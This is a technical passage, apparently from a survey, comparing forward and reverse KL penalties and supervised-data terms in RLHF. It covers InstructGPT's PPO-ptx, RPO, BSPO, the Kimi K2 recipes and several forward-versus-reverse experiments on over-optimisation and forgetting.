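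The penalty acts through the value function, PPO's estimate of the total future reward from a partial answer. When the policy chooses an unsupported token, BSPO replaces this estimate with a fixed minimum value, −15 in the experiments. The policy learns to avoid such tokens but can shift probability among supported ones without an extra penalty. Dai and colleagues prove that, with exact values, repeated updates improve the policy until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

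Their evidence that support matters comes from ordinary PPO runs. They paired each response with one from the initial model and checked whether the proxy reward model ranked the two responses in the same order as a larger gold model. In three runs, the rankings matched for 72–76% of pairs when the policy's response contained only supported tokens, but for 58–62% when it contained an unsupported token (chance is 50%). Responses with unsupported tokens also became more common as training went on, so part of this difference may come from other changes in the policy.

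In the main tests, Alpaca-7B was the initial policy, the gold model had 8 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had between 774 million and 2.7 billion. Under BSPO the gold reward kept rising with the proxy reward, while most of the alternatives over-optimised, including ensembles of four reward models. BSPO also moved safely past the distances from the initial model at which reverse KL penalties of various strengths failed. A further test used GPT-4o in place of human judges. After 158 training steps, the BSPO policy beat the initial model in 62% of comparisons, against 52% for a cautious ensemble and 47% for PPO without a KL penalty. The published pseudocode also keeps an ordinary KL penalty, so BSPO is better seen as an addition to that penalty than a replacement.

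BSPO still relies on a learned model to detect unfamiliar outputs. Its next-token predictor is trained with a supervised loss, as a reference model is, and may assign a probability above the threshold of one in 10,000 to tokens that would never appear in the data. BSPO also tests each token separately, so twenty successive tokens with a probability of 1% each all pass, although the whole sequence has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. A reverse KL penalty would add up those improbabilities. BSPO also doesn't correct the reward model's errors on familiar outputs or stop the policy from dropping modes. A forward KL penalty towards the data does resist mode-dropping, so the two methods could complement each other.

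*GARDO* applies a similar idea to image models by applying the KL penalty only to the samples whose rewards are most uncertain. It finds that penalising about 10% of samples is enough to prevent reward hacking. It also replaces the reference model with the current policy whenever the KL between them passes a threshold, or after a set number of steps. These resets keep the penalty from halting progress, but the ceiling on rare outputs applies only relative to the latest copy, so a series of small permitted changes can take the policy a long way from the original model.

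## Supervised data mixed into language-model reinforcement learning

The two penalties have complementary strengths, so a training run can include both a forward KL towards data and a reverse KL towards a reference model. OpenAI did this in 2022 for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and published the effects of strengthening each penalty.

### What InstructGPT lost in training

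Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They hired about 40 contractors to write example replies and rank model outputs, trained a reward model on the rankings, and ran PPO on prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI. Their PPO objective already included a reverse KL penalty towards the supervised model to limit over-optimisation.

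The contractors much preferred the new models' replies to GPT-3's, but scores fell on several public tests. Two of these, SQuADv2 and DROP, were used to test a fix. Both consist of questions about a passage of text. In SQuADv2 the passage sometimes doesn't contain the answer, and DROP often requires counting or arithmetic.

The fix was to keep training on GPT-3's pretraining text during reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues called this PPO-ptx, and its objective is

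E_π[R(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_SFT(y))] + γ·E_p[log π(x)],

where π_SFT is the supervised model and x is a document from the pretraining distribution p. The last term is a supervised loss with its sign reversed, so up to a constant it equals −γ·KL(p‖π). The objective therefore has a reverse KL penalty towards a model and a forward KL penalty towards data.

They set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. The two coefficients multiply averages over different texts, so their ratio is a poor guide to which penalty is stronger. Training used eight pretraining examples for each reinforcement-learning episode (one reply to one prompt), or about two million over 256,000 episodes.

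The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer. Few-shot prompts include worked examples, unlike zero-shot prompts.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
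| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

The pretraining term recovered all of the few-shot performance lost on SQuADv2 and most of that lost on DROP. It recovered very little on zero-shot DROP, where the supervised baseline had already lost nearly 12 of the 14 points. This suggests that much of the zero-shot loss came from training on the demonstrations, although the comparison is rough because the baseline had more supervised training than the model from which reinforcement learning started. Some of the decline may also be a change of style, since a correct answer gets a lower F1 score when it is written as a full sentence.

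### Raising γ against raising β

Ouyang and colleagues tested both this fix and a simpler one, strengthening the existing penalty, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. With γ at 20 or above, the performance losses on SQuADv2 and DROP disappeared. The reward on held-out prompts fell as γ rose, but only slightly at the values that removed these losses. A γ of 27.8 worked for all three model sizes.

In the other sweep, they set γ to zero, raised β and used the original GPT-3 as the reference model. Even at β = 2.0, a hundred times the default, the scores did not fully recover, and the reward had fallen substantially. Using the supervised model as the reference gave similar results.

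The two penalties had closely related anchors, since GPT-3 is itself a model of the pretraining text, but they differed in the texts they covered as well as in direction. This result therefore doesn't establish that the forward KL works better than the reverse KL. The reverse KL covered the policy's replies to customers, and only about 2.6% of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues categorised asked questions about a supplied passage. The forward KL covered a broad sample of documents. A policy can match GPT-3 closely on requests for stories and brainstorming without recovering GPT-3's reading comprehension. A fairer test of direction would have measured the reverse KL on the policy's continuations of pretraining documents, but Ouyang and colleagues reported no such run.

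The reverse penalty was still necessary with the pretraining term included. Even then, contractors gave poor ratings to models trained with β at 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. Their ratings hardly depended on the exact value of γ. The reverse penalty evidently mattered for the quality of replies, and the forward penalty for skills that customers' prompts rarely required.

### What a pretraining term anchors

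This division follows from the objective. The pretraining term depends only on the probabilities the policy gives to each next token in the documents, while the reward depends on the policy's replies to customers' prompts. If no prompt appeared in the documents and the policy could represent any distribution, the two terms would involve separate probabilities. The optimal reply to a customer would then be the same for every γ, and the pretraining term would offer no protection against reward hacking.

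Real networks use the same parameters for both kinds of text, so the separation is imperfect, as the falling reward at high γ shows. It is still visible in InstructGPT's results on two bias tests, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. Each test gives the model pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as the gender of a pronoun, and measures the entropy of its choice between them, which is 1 bit if it has no preference. When the prompt contained no instruction, PPO-ptx had an average entropy within 0.01 bits of GPT-3's on both tests at all three sizes. PPO without the pretraining term was 0.05 to 0.13 bits lower. When the prompt began with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, PPO-ptx fell 0.10 to 0.17 bits below GPT-3. One would expect this pattern from a penalty that limits changes to the policy on ordinary text much more than changes to its response to instructions, although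 matching averages do not prove that the models made the same choices.

A pretraining anchor can also preserve behaviour that developers want to remove. TruthfulQA is a test built around common misconceptions. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model gave answers that were both true and informative 52.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% for PPO-ptx. At 175 billion parameters, the figures were 75.2% and 68.9%. Both models still beat GPT-3, which scored 19.3% and 25.1% at those sizes. Ouyang and colleagues did not test the cause, but pretraining text contains many misconceptions, which the forward KL would also preserve.

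### Supervised replies to the same kind of prompt

Developers who start from someone else's model often have no access to its pretraining data. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, was developed without such access, so it computes the PTX term on supervised fine-tuning examples instead. This substitution is not evidence that supervised examples work better, but it changes what the penalty does.

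A supervised example pairs a prompt with a good reply. If the prompts resemble those used in reinforcement learning, the forward KL acts on the same probabilities as the reward. It directly penalises a policy that stops giving the kind of reply the demonstrators gave. It may do less to preserve skills that appear in pretraining documents but not in the demonstrations.

The constraint is direct but can be weak. Suppose each prompt has one demonstrated reply, the supervised term has a weight of 0.1 and there is no reverse KL penalty. If the reward model scores some other reply 0.5 higher, the optimal policy gives the demonstration 0.1/0.5, or 20%, of the probability and the higher-scoring reply the other 80%, however strange that reply is. In practice a network generalises from one demonstration to many prompts, so the effect will be less clear-cut.

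A reverse penalty towards a reference model puts a check on the strange reply. With both penalties on the same prompt, the optimal policy satisfies

R(y) − β·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + γ·p(y)/π(y) = c

for every reply y that it can produce, where p is now the distribution of demonstrated replies and c is a constant. If a reply is absent from the demonstrations, the term with γ is zero and the reply's probability has the form of the exponential tilt, so a low reference probability still counts heavily against it. If the demonstrations contain the reply, the term with γ grows as the policy abandons it, which stops its probability from falling exponentially. The combination thus has the useful features of both penalties, but on any reply that the reference model wrongly rates as ordinary, it is no safer than the reverse penalty.

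### A guarantee for a supervised term

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to add supervised data. Unlike InstructGPT, it starts from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on a fixed set of human comparisons without a separate reward model or newly generated replies.

They trace over-optimisation to uncertainty. Many reward functions fit the same comparisons about equally well, and they can disagree wildly about replies unlike any in the data. A cautious developer would choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. In their formulation, an adversary picks the reward function r to minimise

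η·E[r(y) − r(y₀) − β·KL(π‖π_ref)] + L(r),

and the policy is chosen to make this minimum as large as possible. Here y is a reply from the policy, y₀ is a reply from a baseline distribution, L(r) measures how badly r fits the comparisons, and η sets how much the adversary cares about lowering the policy's score. The adversary can mark down an unfamiliar reply without worsening the fit, so the policy gains nothing by exploiting it.

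This looks impractical for a language model, but it simplifies. Under certain conditions one can swap the order and let the policy respond to the reward function. The best response is the exponential tilt of the reference model, which means that r(y₀) equals β·log(π(y₀)/π_ref(y₀)) plus a normalising term. That normalising term cancels against the value of the best response. Apart from a constant, what remains is

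ηβ·E[−log π(y₀)] + the DPO loss.

The first part is an ordinary supervised loss on the baseline's replies, which in Liu and colleagues' experiments are the replies that people preferred. Liu and colleagues call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO).

Their smallest example has three possible replies, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain a single comparison, in which a beat b. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of b's probability to a's, so it reaches its minimum whenever b has zero probability. A policy that splits its probability equally between a and c therefore has the same loss as one that always produces a. The supervised term favours the second policy because it raises the probability of a. DPO already includes an implicit reverse KL penalty, but for any one comparison, changing its β alters the size of the update and not its direction.

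The main theorem compares the resulting policy with any competitor π. With high probability, the competitor's true reward is higher by at most

[√6·(1 + e^B)²·(C² + 1)·ι + 4·KL(π‖π_ref)] / (4√N).

N is the number of comparisons and B is the largest possible reward. C measures how poorly the comparisons cover the competitor's replies, and ι grows slowly with the complexity of the set of candidate reward functions. The gap shrinks as 1/√N, and the comparisons need to cover only the competitor's replies, not every reply a policy might produce. A policy trained this way should therefore do nearly as well as the best policy that the comparisons cover.

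The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference in their rewards. It also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and lies between 0 and B. Swapping the order requires the set of candidates to be compact and to satisfy a convexity-like condition. This holds for linear reward models, but it is far from obvious that it holds for a neural network.

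The factor (1 + e^B)² can also make the bound useless. If B is 1, a few hundred comparisons can be enough for an informative bound in the best case. If B is 5, even with perfect coverage, a single candidate reward function and a 5% chance of failure, the bound falls below the trivial limit of 5 only when N exceeds about 22 million. The theorem explains why a supervised term might help but does not show that it will help with an ordinary-sized dataset.

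Liu and colleagues tested RPO on the training set-ups of two open chat models, Zephyr-7b-beta and Zephyr-7b-gemma. The probability of the preferred replies fell substantially during plain DPO training. RPO greatly reduced the fall, as it was almost bound to, because its supervised term directly raises those probabilities. The more informative result is that RPO also beat DPO on prompts like those in the training data and on two standard chat benchmarks, MT-bench and AlpacaEval 2.0.

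The guarantee does not carry over to PPO-ptx or Safe RLHF. Those methods optimise against one fixed reward model, and adding a supervised loss does not lower the rewards that model assigns to unfamiliar replies. In RPO, the protection comes from choosing the reward function adversarially, and the supervised loss follows algebraically from that choice.

### Published recipes from 2025 and 2026

The Chinese company Moonshot AI revived InstructGPT's term when training Kimi K2, a language model with about a trillion parameters released in 2025. During reinforcement learning, it added a loss, also called PTX, computed on hand-selected, high-quality examples. Moonshot said this was meant to keep the model from forgetting valuable data and from overfitting to the limited set of tasks used in training. It credited the term with substantially improving generalisation across domains, but published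 no ablation to support this.

K2 had no penalty towards a fixed reference model. In each round, training minimised the average of

(R(y) − R̄ − τ·log(π(y)/π_old(y)))²,

where R̄ is the average reward of the sampled replies to the prompt and π_old is the policy from the previous round. The expression is zero when π(y) = π_old(y)·exp((R(y) − R̄)/τ), which is the exponential tilt of the previous policy with R̄ standing in for the exact normaliser. As with the resets in *GARDO*, small steps away from a moving anchor can add up. If every round reached its target exactly and the rewards stayed the same, n rounds would multiply the original probabilities by exp(n·R/τ), up to normalisation. That is the optimum for a reverse penalty towards the original policy with a weight of only τ/n. The supervised term was therefore the only part of the published objective with a fixed anchor.

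*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a different objective for the successor. Training subtracts τ·(log(π/π_old))² for each token, which is twice the k2 estimator used as a loss. It also discards the gradient from any token whose log-ratio leaves a set range. The report calls this masking essential for stability in long tasks with many tool calls, and presents it as a remedy for differences between the generation and training software. It does not mention reward hacking in this context.

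K2.5's published objective has no supervised term. This is weak evidence that Moonshot dropped the PTX loss it used in K2, because K2's main formula also omitted that loss, which appeared only as an addition. The K2.5 report does not compare training with and without a supervised term.

Lambert argues that reference penalties declined because programs now verify many answers, but this only partly fits K2.5. Moonshot used verifiable rewards for reasoning tasks, but relied on learned reward models for chat and for judging qualities such as helpfulness and visual appeal. To reduce hacking of the learned rewards, it scored replies with several alternative rubrics, thus guarding against a flawed reward through the reward itself instead of the KL penalty.

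Some recent work still uses a fixed reference. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026), which studies models that use tools to answer questions about images, keeps a KL penalty towards the supervised checkpoint while training on about 37,000 problems. It takes most of its settings from an earlier recipe called ProRL. Lambert, by contrast, found that GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have no reference penalty. Practice therefore varies, but these cases are too few to establish what is now standard.

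### Is forgetting still a reason to add data?

Two papers from 2025 suggest that reinforcement learning may need less protection from forgetting than Moonshot's reasoning implies. *RL's Razor* (2025) finds that a fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the base model on the new task is a good predictor of how much earlier knowledge it has lost. Reinforcement learning tends to reach a given accuracy on the new task with a smaller divergence than supervised fine-tuning does, and so forgets less. Supervised training on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning produced the same trade-off between accuracy and forgetting, so the trade-off depended on the distribution the model learned rather than the algorithm.

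*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, and attributes this to training on the policy's own samples rather than to KL regularisation. Supervised training on outputs from the initial model did not provide this benefit, but training on outputs regenerated at each epoch substantially reduced forgetting.

InstructGPT's few-shot score on SQuADv2 was 14 points lower after PPO than for the supervised baseline, even though PPO trains on the policy's own samples. Keeping the policy close to GPT-3 on customers' prompts did not fully restore the lost skills, possibly because the supervised stage had already moved the model away from GPT-3 and a penalty measured on those prompts is slow to undo damage on other tasks. InstructGPT also optimised a learned reward over a very broad range of requests. It would be unwise to assume, without testing, that a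 run with a learned reward will preserve old skills.

The two papers are relevant to the choice of supervised examples. Replies that the policy would rarely write itself produce larger updates, so they may themselves cause some forgetting. Replies sampled from the current policy would produce smaller updates, but they would change as the policy drifted and so could not serve as a fixed anchor.

### What each anchor costs

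A reverse penalty towards a reference model requires a frozen copy of that model and one extra pass over every reply. The pass computes no gradients, so it takes roughly a third of the arithmetic of a training step on the same tokens. Memory can be the larger burden. For a model the size of Kimi K2, with 1.04 trillion parameters, a second copy occupies about a terabyte even at one byte per parameter. A penalty towards the previous policy needs no second copy, because the training code can record that policy's log-probabilities before it updates the parameters.

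A supervised term needs no second model but requires full training steps on extra data. InstructGPT used eight pretraining examples per episode, which doubled the training time. With four examples per episode and the same γ, the loss on pretraining text often rose during the run, probably because the smaller sample made the gradient noisier. Using 32 gave better human ratings in preliminary tests, but training took several times as long.

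Mixing pretraining data into reinforcement learning took OpenAI little extra compute in 2022. The PPO-ptx run for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining, so doubling the length of the run added less than 1% of the pretraining compute. The data also made training more stable. Without the data, every run at 1.3 and 6 billion parameters diverged once the learning rate exceeded about 8×10⁻⁶, while runs with the data were less sensitive to the learning rate.

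The effort of choosing the data is harder to estimate. A reference model covers every prompt automatically, though not always accurately, while a dataset protects only what it contains. Someone has to obtain the data, decide what to include and set its weight. Moonshot selected K2's examples by hand. The protection can also weaken over a long training run. When Ouyang and colleagues doubled the number of episodes for their smallest model, its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below, even though the pretraining term was in place throughout.

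## Experiments that compare the two directions

InstructGPT applied its two penalties to different texts, so we can't use its results to determine which direction works better. Several other studies have compared forward and reverse KL penalties in otherwise similar training runs. Their main results conflict, partly because the studies use different anchors and measure different outcomes, and partly because some runs probably did not apply the penalty they were named after.

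### Anchoring to the initial model

An early comparison came from f-DPO, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023). It extends DPO to divergences other than the reverse KL. The forward version follows from the formula for the optimal policy under a forward penalty, which rearranges to R(y) = Λ − β·anchor(y)/π(y). For a preferred reply y₁ and a rejected reply y₂ to the same prompt, Λ cancels and the difference in reward is

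β·[anchor(y₂)/π(y₂) − anchor(y₁)/π(y₁)].

Training tries to increase this difference. Both ratios start at 1, so raising the probability of the preferred reply can add at most β. Lowering the probability of the rejected reply can add any amount, because each halving doubles its ratio. With a reverse KL, the difference contains log-ratios instead, so doubling the preferred reply's probability adds as much as halving the rejected reply's. The forward KL therefore rewards suppressing rejected replies more than promoting preferred ones. On dialogue data, the reverse KL matched human preferences best, while the forward KL matched them less well but produced more varied replies.

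*The Choice of Divergence* also uses the initial model as its anchor, but measures the forward KL on answers that this model generated before training, to problems it already solved reliably. The policy trains on the harder problems without a penalty. Using stored answers avoids running a reference model during training. The experiments measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Ordinary training with a reverse penalty tended to raise pass@1 but lower pass@k for larger k, a sign of lost diversity. The forward penalty largely prevented this decline. The result supports rehearsing old solutions, but the forward and reverse runs also differed in the sampler and in which problems the penalty covered.

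The reverse KL did better in a comparison on mathematics. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 12,000 problems with checkable answers, with a frozen copy of the initial model as the anchor. Its method, FRPO, computes GRPO's advantage from the rewards and then subtracts, at each token, the estimated KL from that token to the end of the answer. It estimates the KL in both directions from the policy's own samples. Two of the four runs also subtract from the KL term a baseline equal to the batch's average KL per token times the number of tokens left. The table gives pass@16 in per cent, using the k3 estimator in each direction.

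| Test | Reverse | Forward | Reverse, with baseline | Forward, with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.82 | 75.62 | 68.27 | 75.21 |
| AIME24 | 32.23 | 22.32 | 20.63 | 20.68 |
| AIME25 | 11.76 | 18.94 | 19.89 | 10.45 |
| AMC23 | 79.16 | 70.55 | 76.36 | 72.66 |
| OlympiadBench | 58.57 | 53.05 | 54.14 | 52.50 |
| MinervaMath | 48.02 | 46.37 | 47.82 | 46.86 |

The reverse KL scored higher on five of the six tests without the baseline and on four with it. But adding the baseline lowered the reverse run's MATH500 score by 16.6 points, more than the 9.2-point gap between the two directions, and changed which direction scored higher on both MATH500 and AIME25. Because the results are this sensitive to a secondary setting, they are weak evidence about which direction works better. The paper suggests that the forward KL kept the policy's entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

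The estimator is another problem. According to the implementation notes, the k3 version of FRPO puts k3 into the advantage for the current token as well as later ones. At the current token, this gives the gradient of the reverse KL minus the forward KL, as it does when k3 is in the reward. The "reverse" run was therefore only partly trained with a reverse KL.

The paper's main results also compare the two directions less directly, through FRPO and its closest competitor, GRPO with a KL loss. FRPO normally uses k1, which gives the correct reverse KL gradient when it enters the advantage, while GRPO's usual k3 loss follows a forward KL. If the competitor used k3, the reverse KL had the higher pass@16 on four of six tests with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, two with a 4-billion-parameter model and all six with a 30-billion-parameter model. The gaps were large with the 30-billion-parameter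 model, at 96.1% against 90.2% on MATH500 and 45.2% against 22.0% on AIME25. FRPO also accounts for each token's effect on later ones, so we cannot attribute these gaps to direction alone.

In the same experiments, all three models collapsed when the reverse KL was put in the reward, the placement that Shah and colleagues had found most accurate. The paper attributes this to GRPO's normalisation, which divides the rewards for each problem by their standard deviation. When all five sampled answers to a problem are correct, their rewards differ only in the KL term, and the division scales those differences up to full size however small β is. FRPO avoids this by adding the KL after the normalisation. In these experiments, the same direction and anchor gave either the best results or a collapse, depending on where the penalty was added.

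### Anchoring to the policy itself

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, changed the direction of only one of two penalties. Their method, Dual-PPO, has a reverse KL penalty towards the initial model and another towards π_t, a recent version of the policy. A variant called Dual-Mix-PPO keeps the first and replaces the second with a forward KL, KL(π_t‖π). They trained Qwen2-7B to give helpful replies, using scores from 1 to 10 from Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the reward. Across three random seeds, Dual-Mix-PPO learned more steadily than Dual-PPO but ended with a lower reward. The published evidence is a set of reward curves on 1,000 test prompts, scored by the same model that supplied the training reward.

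He and colleagues conclude that the forward KL covers too many of the recent policy's modes and so restricts exploration. However, their formula for the variant does not restrain the policy as a forward penalty should. It subtracts a multiple of (π_t/π)·log(π_t/π) from the reward. The average of this quantity over the policy's outputs is KL(π_t‖π), but an estimator in the reward supplies only one of the gradient's two terms, and that term points the wrong way.

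For example, if the recent policy π_t gives two outputs a probability of 0.5 each and the current policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the first output receives a bonus of 0.15 and the second a deduction of 0.28, before multiplication by the penalty weight. The term therefore favours the output that has already become more likely. In general, if we treat an output as a single unit, this term pushes the policy to increase the average squared log-ratio between itself and π_t. If the code follows the formula, the run tested a small push away from the recent policy, so its result can't tell us how well a forward KL penalty works. In addition, the published hyperparameter searches cover Dual-PPO but not the mixed variant.

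*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* reports the opposite result for another anchor close to the current policy. The method is meant to keep words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which can start a new line of reasoning, from disappearing during training. To build the anchor at each position, it takes the policy's distribution over next tokens, removes every token less than 2% as likely as the most likely one, and rescales the rest to sum to one.

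The penalty applies only when a sampled token is among the least likely 1% in the batch, has survived the filter and belongs to an answer that scored below average. In tests with Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems, the forward KL to the filtered copy clearly outperformed the reverse KL. The paper shows this in training curves but gives no figures for the difference. The complete method averaged 60.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 57.4% for GRPO trained in the same way on fresh samples, but that comparison also includes the effects of the filter and the selective use of the penalty.

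In these runs the method rebuilds the anchor from the current policy at every step. If the filter removes a share ε of the probability, the forward KL is −ln(1 − ε), or 0.02 nats when ε is 2%. Reducing this KL moves probability from the removed tokens to the others in proportion to their current probabilities. If "wait" becomes rarer in the policy, it also becomes rarer in the anchor. A fixed anchor would pull a token back more strongly as it became rarer, whereas this one mainly suppresses the unlikely tokens that the paper treats as noise.

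The reverse KL to the filtered copy is infinite because the policy gives some probability to tokens that the copy excludes. A usable reverse penalty therefore requires changing the anchor, for example by giving the excluded tokens a tiny probability. If those tokens share a total probability of one in a hundred million and ε is 2%, the reverse KL is 0.27 nats, about 13 times the forward KL. Using the same β for both would then make the reverse penalty much stronger than the forward one. This fits the paper's explanation that the reverse KL forced the policy to imitate an imperfect anchor too closely, but it also means a weaker reverse penalty might have done better.

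### A learned objective checked in a simulator

The mathematics papers used programs to check answers, and He and colleagues scored both directions with the model that had supplied the reward. In *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024) could test whether optimising a learned preference improved behaviour, because a simulator measured how well the trained robots did their tasks.

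The policies are small diffusion models that generate a robot's actions by removing noise. Each policy first learned to imitate a dataset of recorded behaviour, then trained on pairs of recorded segments. A script labelled the better segment in each pair. The forward KL version adds the diffusion loss on the dataset to a DPO-style preference loss. The reverse KL version is an existing form of DPO for diffusion models, with the imitation policy as its reference. A third version has no penalty.

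The table shows how much the success rate or total simulated reward changed during preference training, as a percentage of its starting value. The first three tasks use a robot arm, and the others involve walking, hopping and running.

| Task | Forward KL | Reverse KL | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | +40.0 | +21.7 | −42.1 |
| Open a drawer | +47.2 | +6.9 | −73.7 |
| Press a button | +58.6 | +60.9 | −100.0 |
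| Walker | +75.4 | −88.7 | −95.1 |
| Hopper | +64.8 | −33.9 | −98.4 |
| Half-cheetah | +14.9 | −45.3 | −100.6 |

The forward version did better on five of the six tasks and was the only one that improved every policy. The button result is effectively a tie because each figure has an error of about 21 points. The runs without a penalty clearly show over-optimisation. On drawer opening and Walker, the two tasks for which Shan and colleagues plot the details, the unpenalised policy became better at separating preferred segments from rejected ones while its performance in the simulator collapsed.

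They attribute the forward version's success to the way it prevents actions unlike those in the data. A two-dimensional demonstration seems to support this. The data formed several clusters, and the reward increased without limit in one direction. The reverse version generated many high-reward points outside the clusters, while the forward version stayed mostly inside them. The optimal policies would do the opposite, since only an exact reverse penalty always keeps the policy within the anchor's support.

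This happens because DPO trains on recorded segments and never samples an action from the policy. In the reverse version, the loss depends on the difference between two segments' noise-prediction errors, and the reference model supplies a fixed offset. The policy can reduce this loss by making both segments less likely, as long as the rejected one declines more. It evidently did so, since the measured errors rose on both kinds of segment. The lost probability went to actions outside the recorded pairs, where training never measured the reverse KL.

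The added diffusion loss counteracts this by keeping the recorded behaviour likely, much as the supervised term in RPO did for preferred replies. The robot experiment is therefore good evidence for adding a supervised loss to offline preference training. It provides much less evidence about a reverse KL measured on samples from the policy, as in standard RLHF.

This is compatible with Cai and colleagues' argument for the reverse KL in robot control, because a diffusion policy can represent separate clusters of actions and so has less need to assign probability to the actions between them.

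### Why the results conflict

| Study | Anchor | Where the penalty is measured | Outcome | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-DPO | initial model | human comparisons | match to preferences; diversity | reverse; forward |
| *The Choice of Divergence* | initial model | stored answers (forward) | pass@k | forward |
| *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* | initial model | policy's answers | pass@16 | reverse on most tests |
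| He and colleagues | recent policy | policy's replies | reward from the training judge | reverse |
| *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* | filtered current policy | positions in the policy's answers | mathematics accuracy | forward |
| Shan and colleagues | recorded behaviour | recorded segments | performance in a simulator | forward |

Some of these results are compatible. A policy can give more varied replies while matching preferences less well, as f-DPO's forward version did. Greater diversity also does not always raise Pass@16, since a policy can spread probability over more wrong answers without solving more problems. The forward KL's benefit in *The Choice of Divergence* came from rehearsing answers to problems the initial model could already solve, where varied outputs were likely to be correct.

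The anchors also constrain the policy differently. A penalty towards a recent policy, as in Kimi K2, limits each update but not the total change, which only a fixed anchor resists. Even if the forward term had worked as intended, He and colleagues' steadier curves would therefore be little evidence of protection from reward hacking.

The four studies from 2024 to 2026 whose numbers or curves appear above do not compare the two directions at equal proxy reward, so their results may reflect how far each penalty let the policy move. A more informative experiment would sweep β separately for each direction, with the same anchor and correct gradients, and plot an independent quality measure against proxy reward.

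Of the six studies, only the robot experiment bears directly on over-optimisation, because it tests a flawed learned objective against an independent outcome. The mathematics studies used checkable answers, so they are mainly evidence about accuracy and exploration. None of the six isolates the direction of the KL penalty as the reason a policy avoided over-optimisation.

### Forgetting: new data against old data

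A protective forward KL penalty is measured from the old data, whereas the forward KL that supervised fine-tuning minimises is measured from the new data. Research on forgetting, which finds that supervised fine-tuning tends to erase more of a model's earlier abilities than reinforcement learning does, therefore does not undermine the case for a forward penalty.

*RL's Razor* compared the two kinds of training on a robot-control task and, using a language model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics, science questions and tool use. It measured performance on the new task and on unrelated benchmarks. Its predictor, KL(initial‖fine-tuned), accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment.

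In the small experiment, many different labellings counted as correct, so the researchers could also construct the correct one closest to the initial model's predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The loss was still a forward KL to new data, but fitting the data now required a much smaller change to the model.

The choice of data matters because two fully accurate policies can have very different reverse KLs from the initial model. Suppose the initial model answers a new kind of question correctly in one style 30% of the time and in another style 1% of the time, and is otherwise wrong. A policy that drops only the wrong answers is fully accurate and has a reverse KL of −ln 0.31, or 1.17 nats. A policy that perfectly fits demonstrations written only in the rarer style is also fully accurate, but its reverse KL is −ln 0.01,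 or 4.61 nats. Reinforcement learning tends towards the first policy because it samples the common style far more often.

*Retaining by Doing* tested Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. Reinforcement learning led to less forgetting, with similar or better scores on the new task. The paper also simulated policies made of bell curves. With a single curve, training with the forward KL caused less forgetting, which fits the usual intuition that mode-seeking causes forgetting. That intuition failed when the policy had separate curves for old and new behaviour. Fitting the new task with the forward KL then drew probability away from the old behaviour, while the reverse KL could move one curve onto the new target and leave the other in place.

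Adding old data changes the target itself. If p_new and p_old are the distributions of new and old examples for the same prompts, maximising

E_new[log π] + γ·E_old[log π]

gives the optimal policy (p_new + γ·p_old)/(1 + γ). When γ is 0, nothing in the objective preserves the old outputs. When γ is 1, they keep half of the probability. Both terms are forward KLs, up to constants, and they pull in opposite directions wherever the two sets of examples disagree. If the old examples have different prompts, as InstructGPT's pretraining documents did, a flexible model can satisfy both terms.

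### Forward KL to a reward-weighted target

A policy can also learn from the reward by minimising a forward KL. Distribution matching policy optimisation (DMPO), presented at ICML 2026, builds a target distribution that gives more weight to high-reward outputs and trains the policy to match it with a forward KL. This may help the policy keep several good solutions, but it can also move the policy further from the initial model, because the KL measures divergence from the reward-weighted target. Any limit on that movement has to come from how the target is built.

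He and colleagues' main method, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR), shows both roles in one algorithm. Its two reverse penalties make the optimal policy proportional to

π₀(y)^α · π_t(y)^(1−α) · exp(A(y)/β),

where π₀ is the initial model, A is the advantage and α divides the penalty between the initial and recent policies. DAR then fits the policy to this target with a forward KL. In practice, it samples replies from π_t and trains on them with a supervised loss, giving each reply a weight of (π₀/π_t)^α·exp(A/β), capped at 20.

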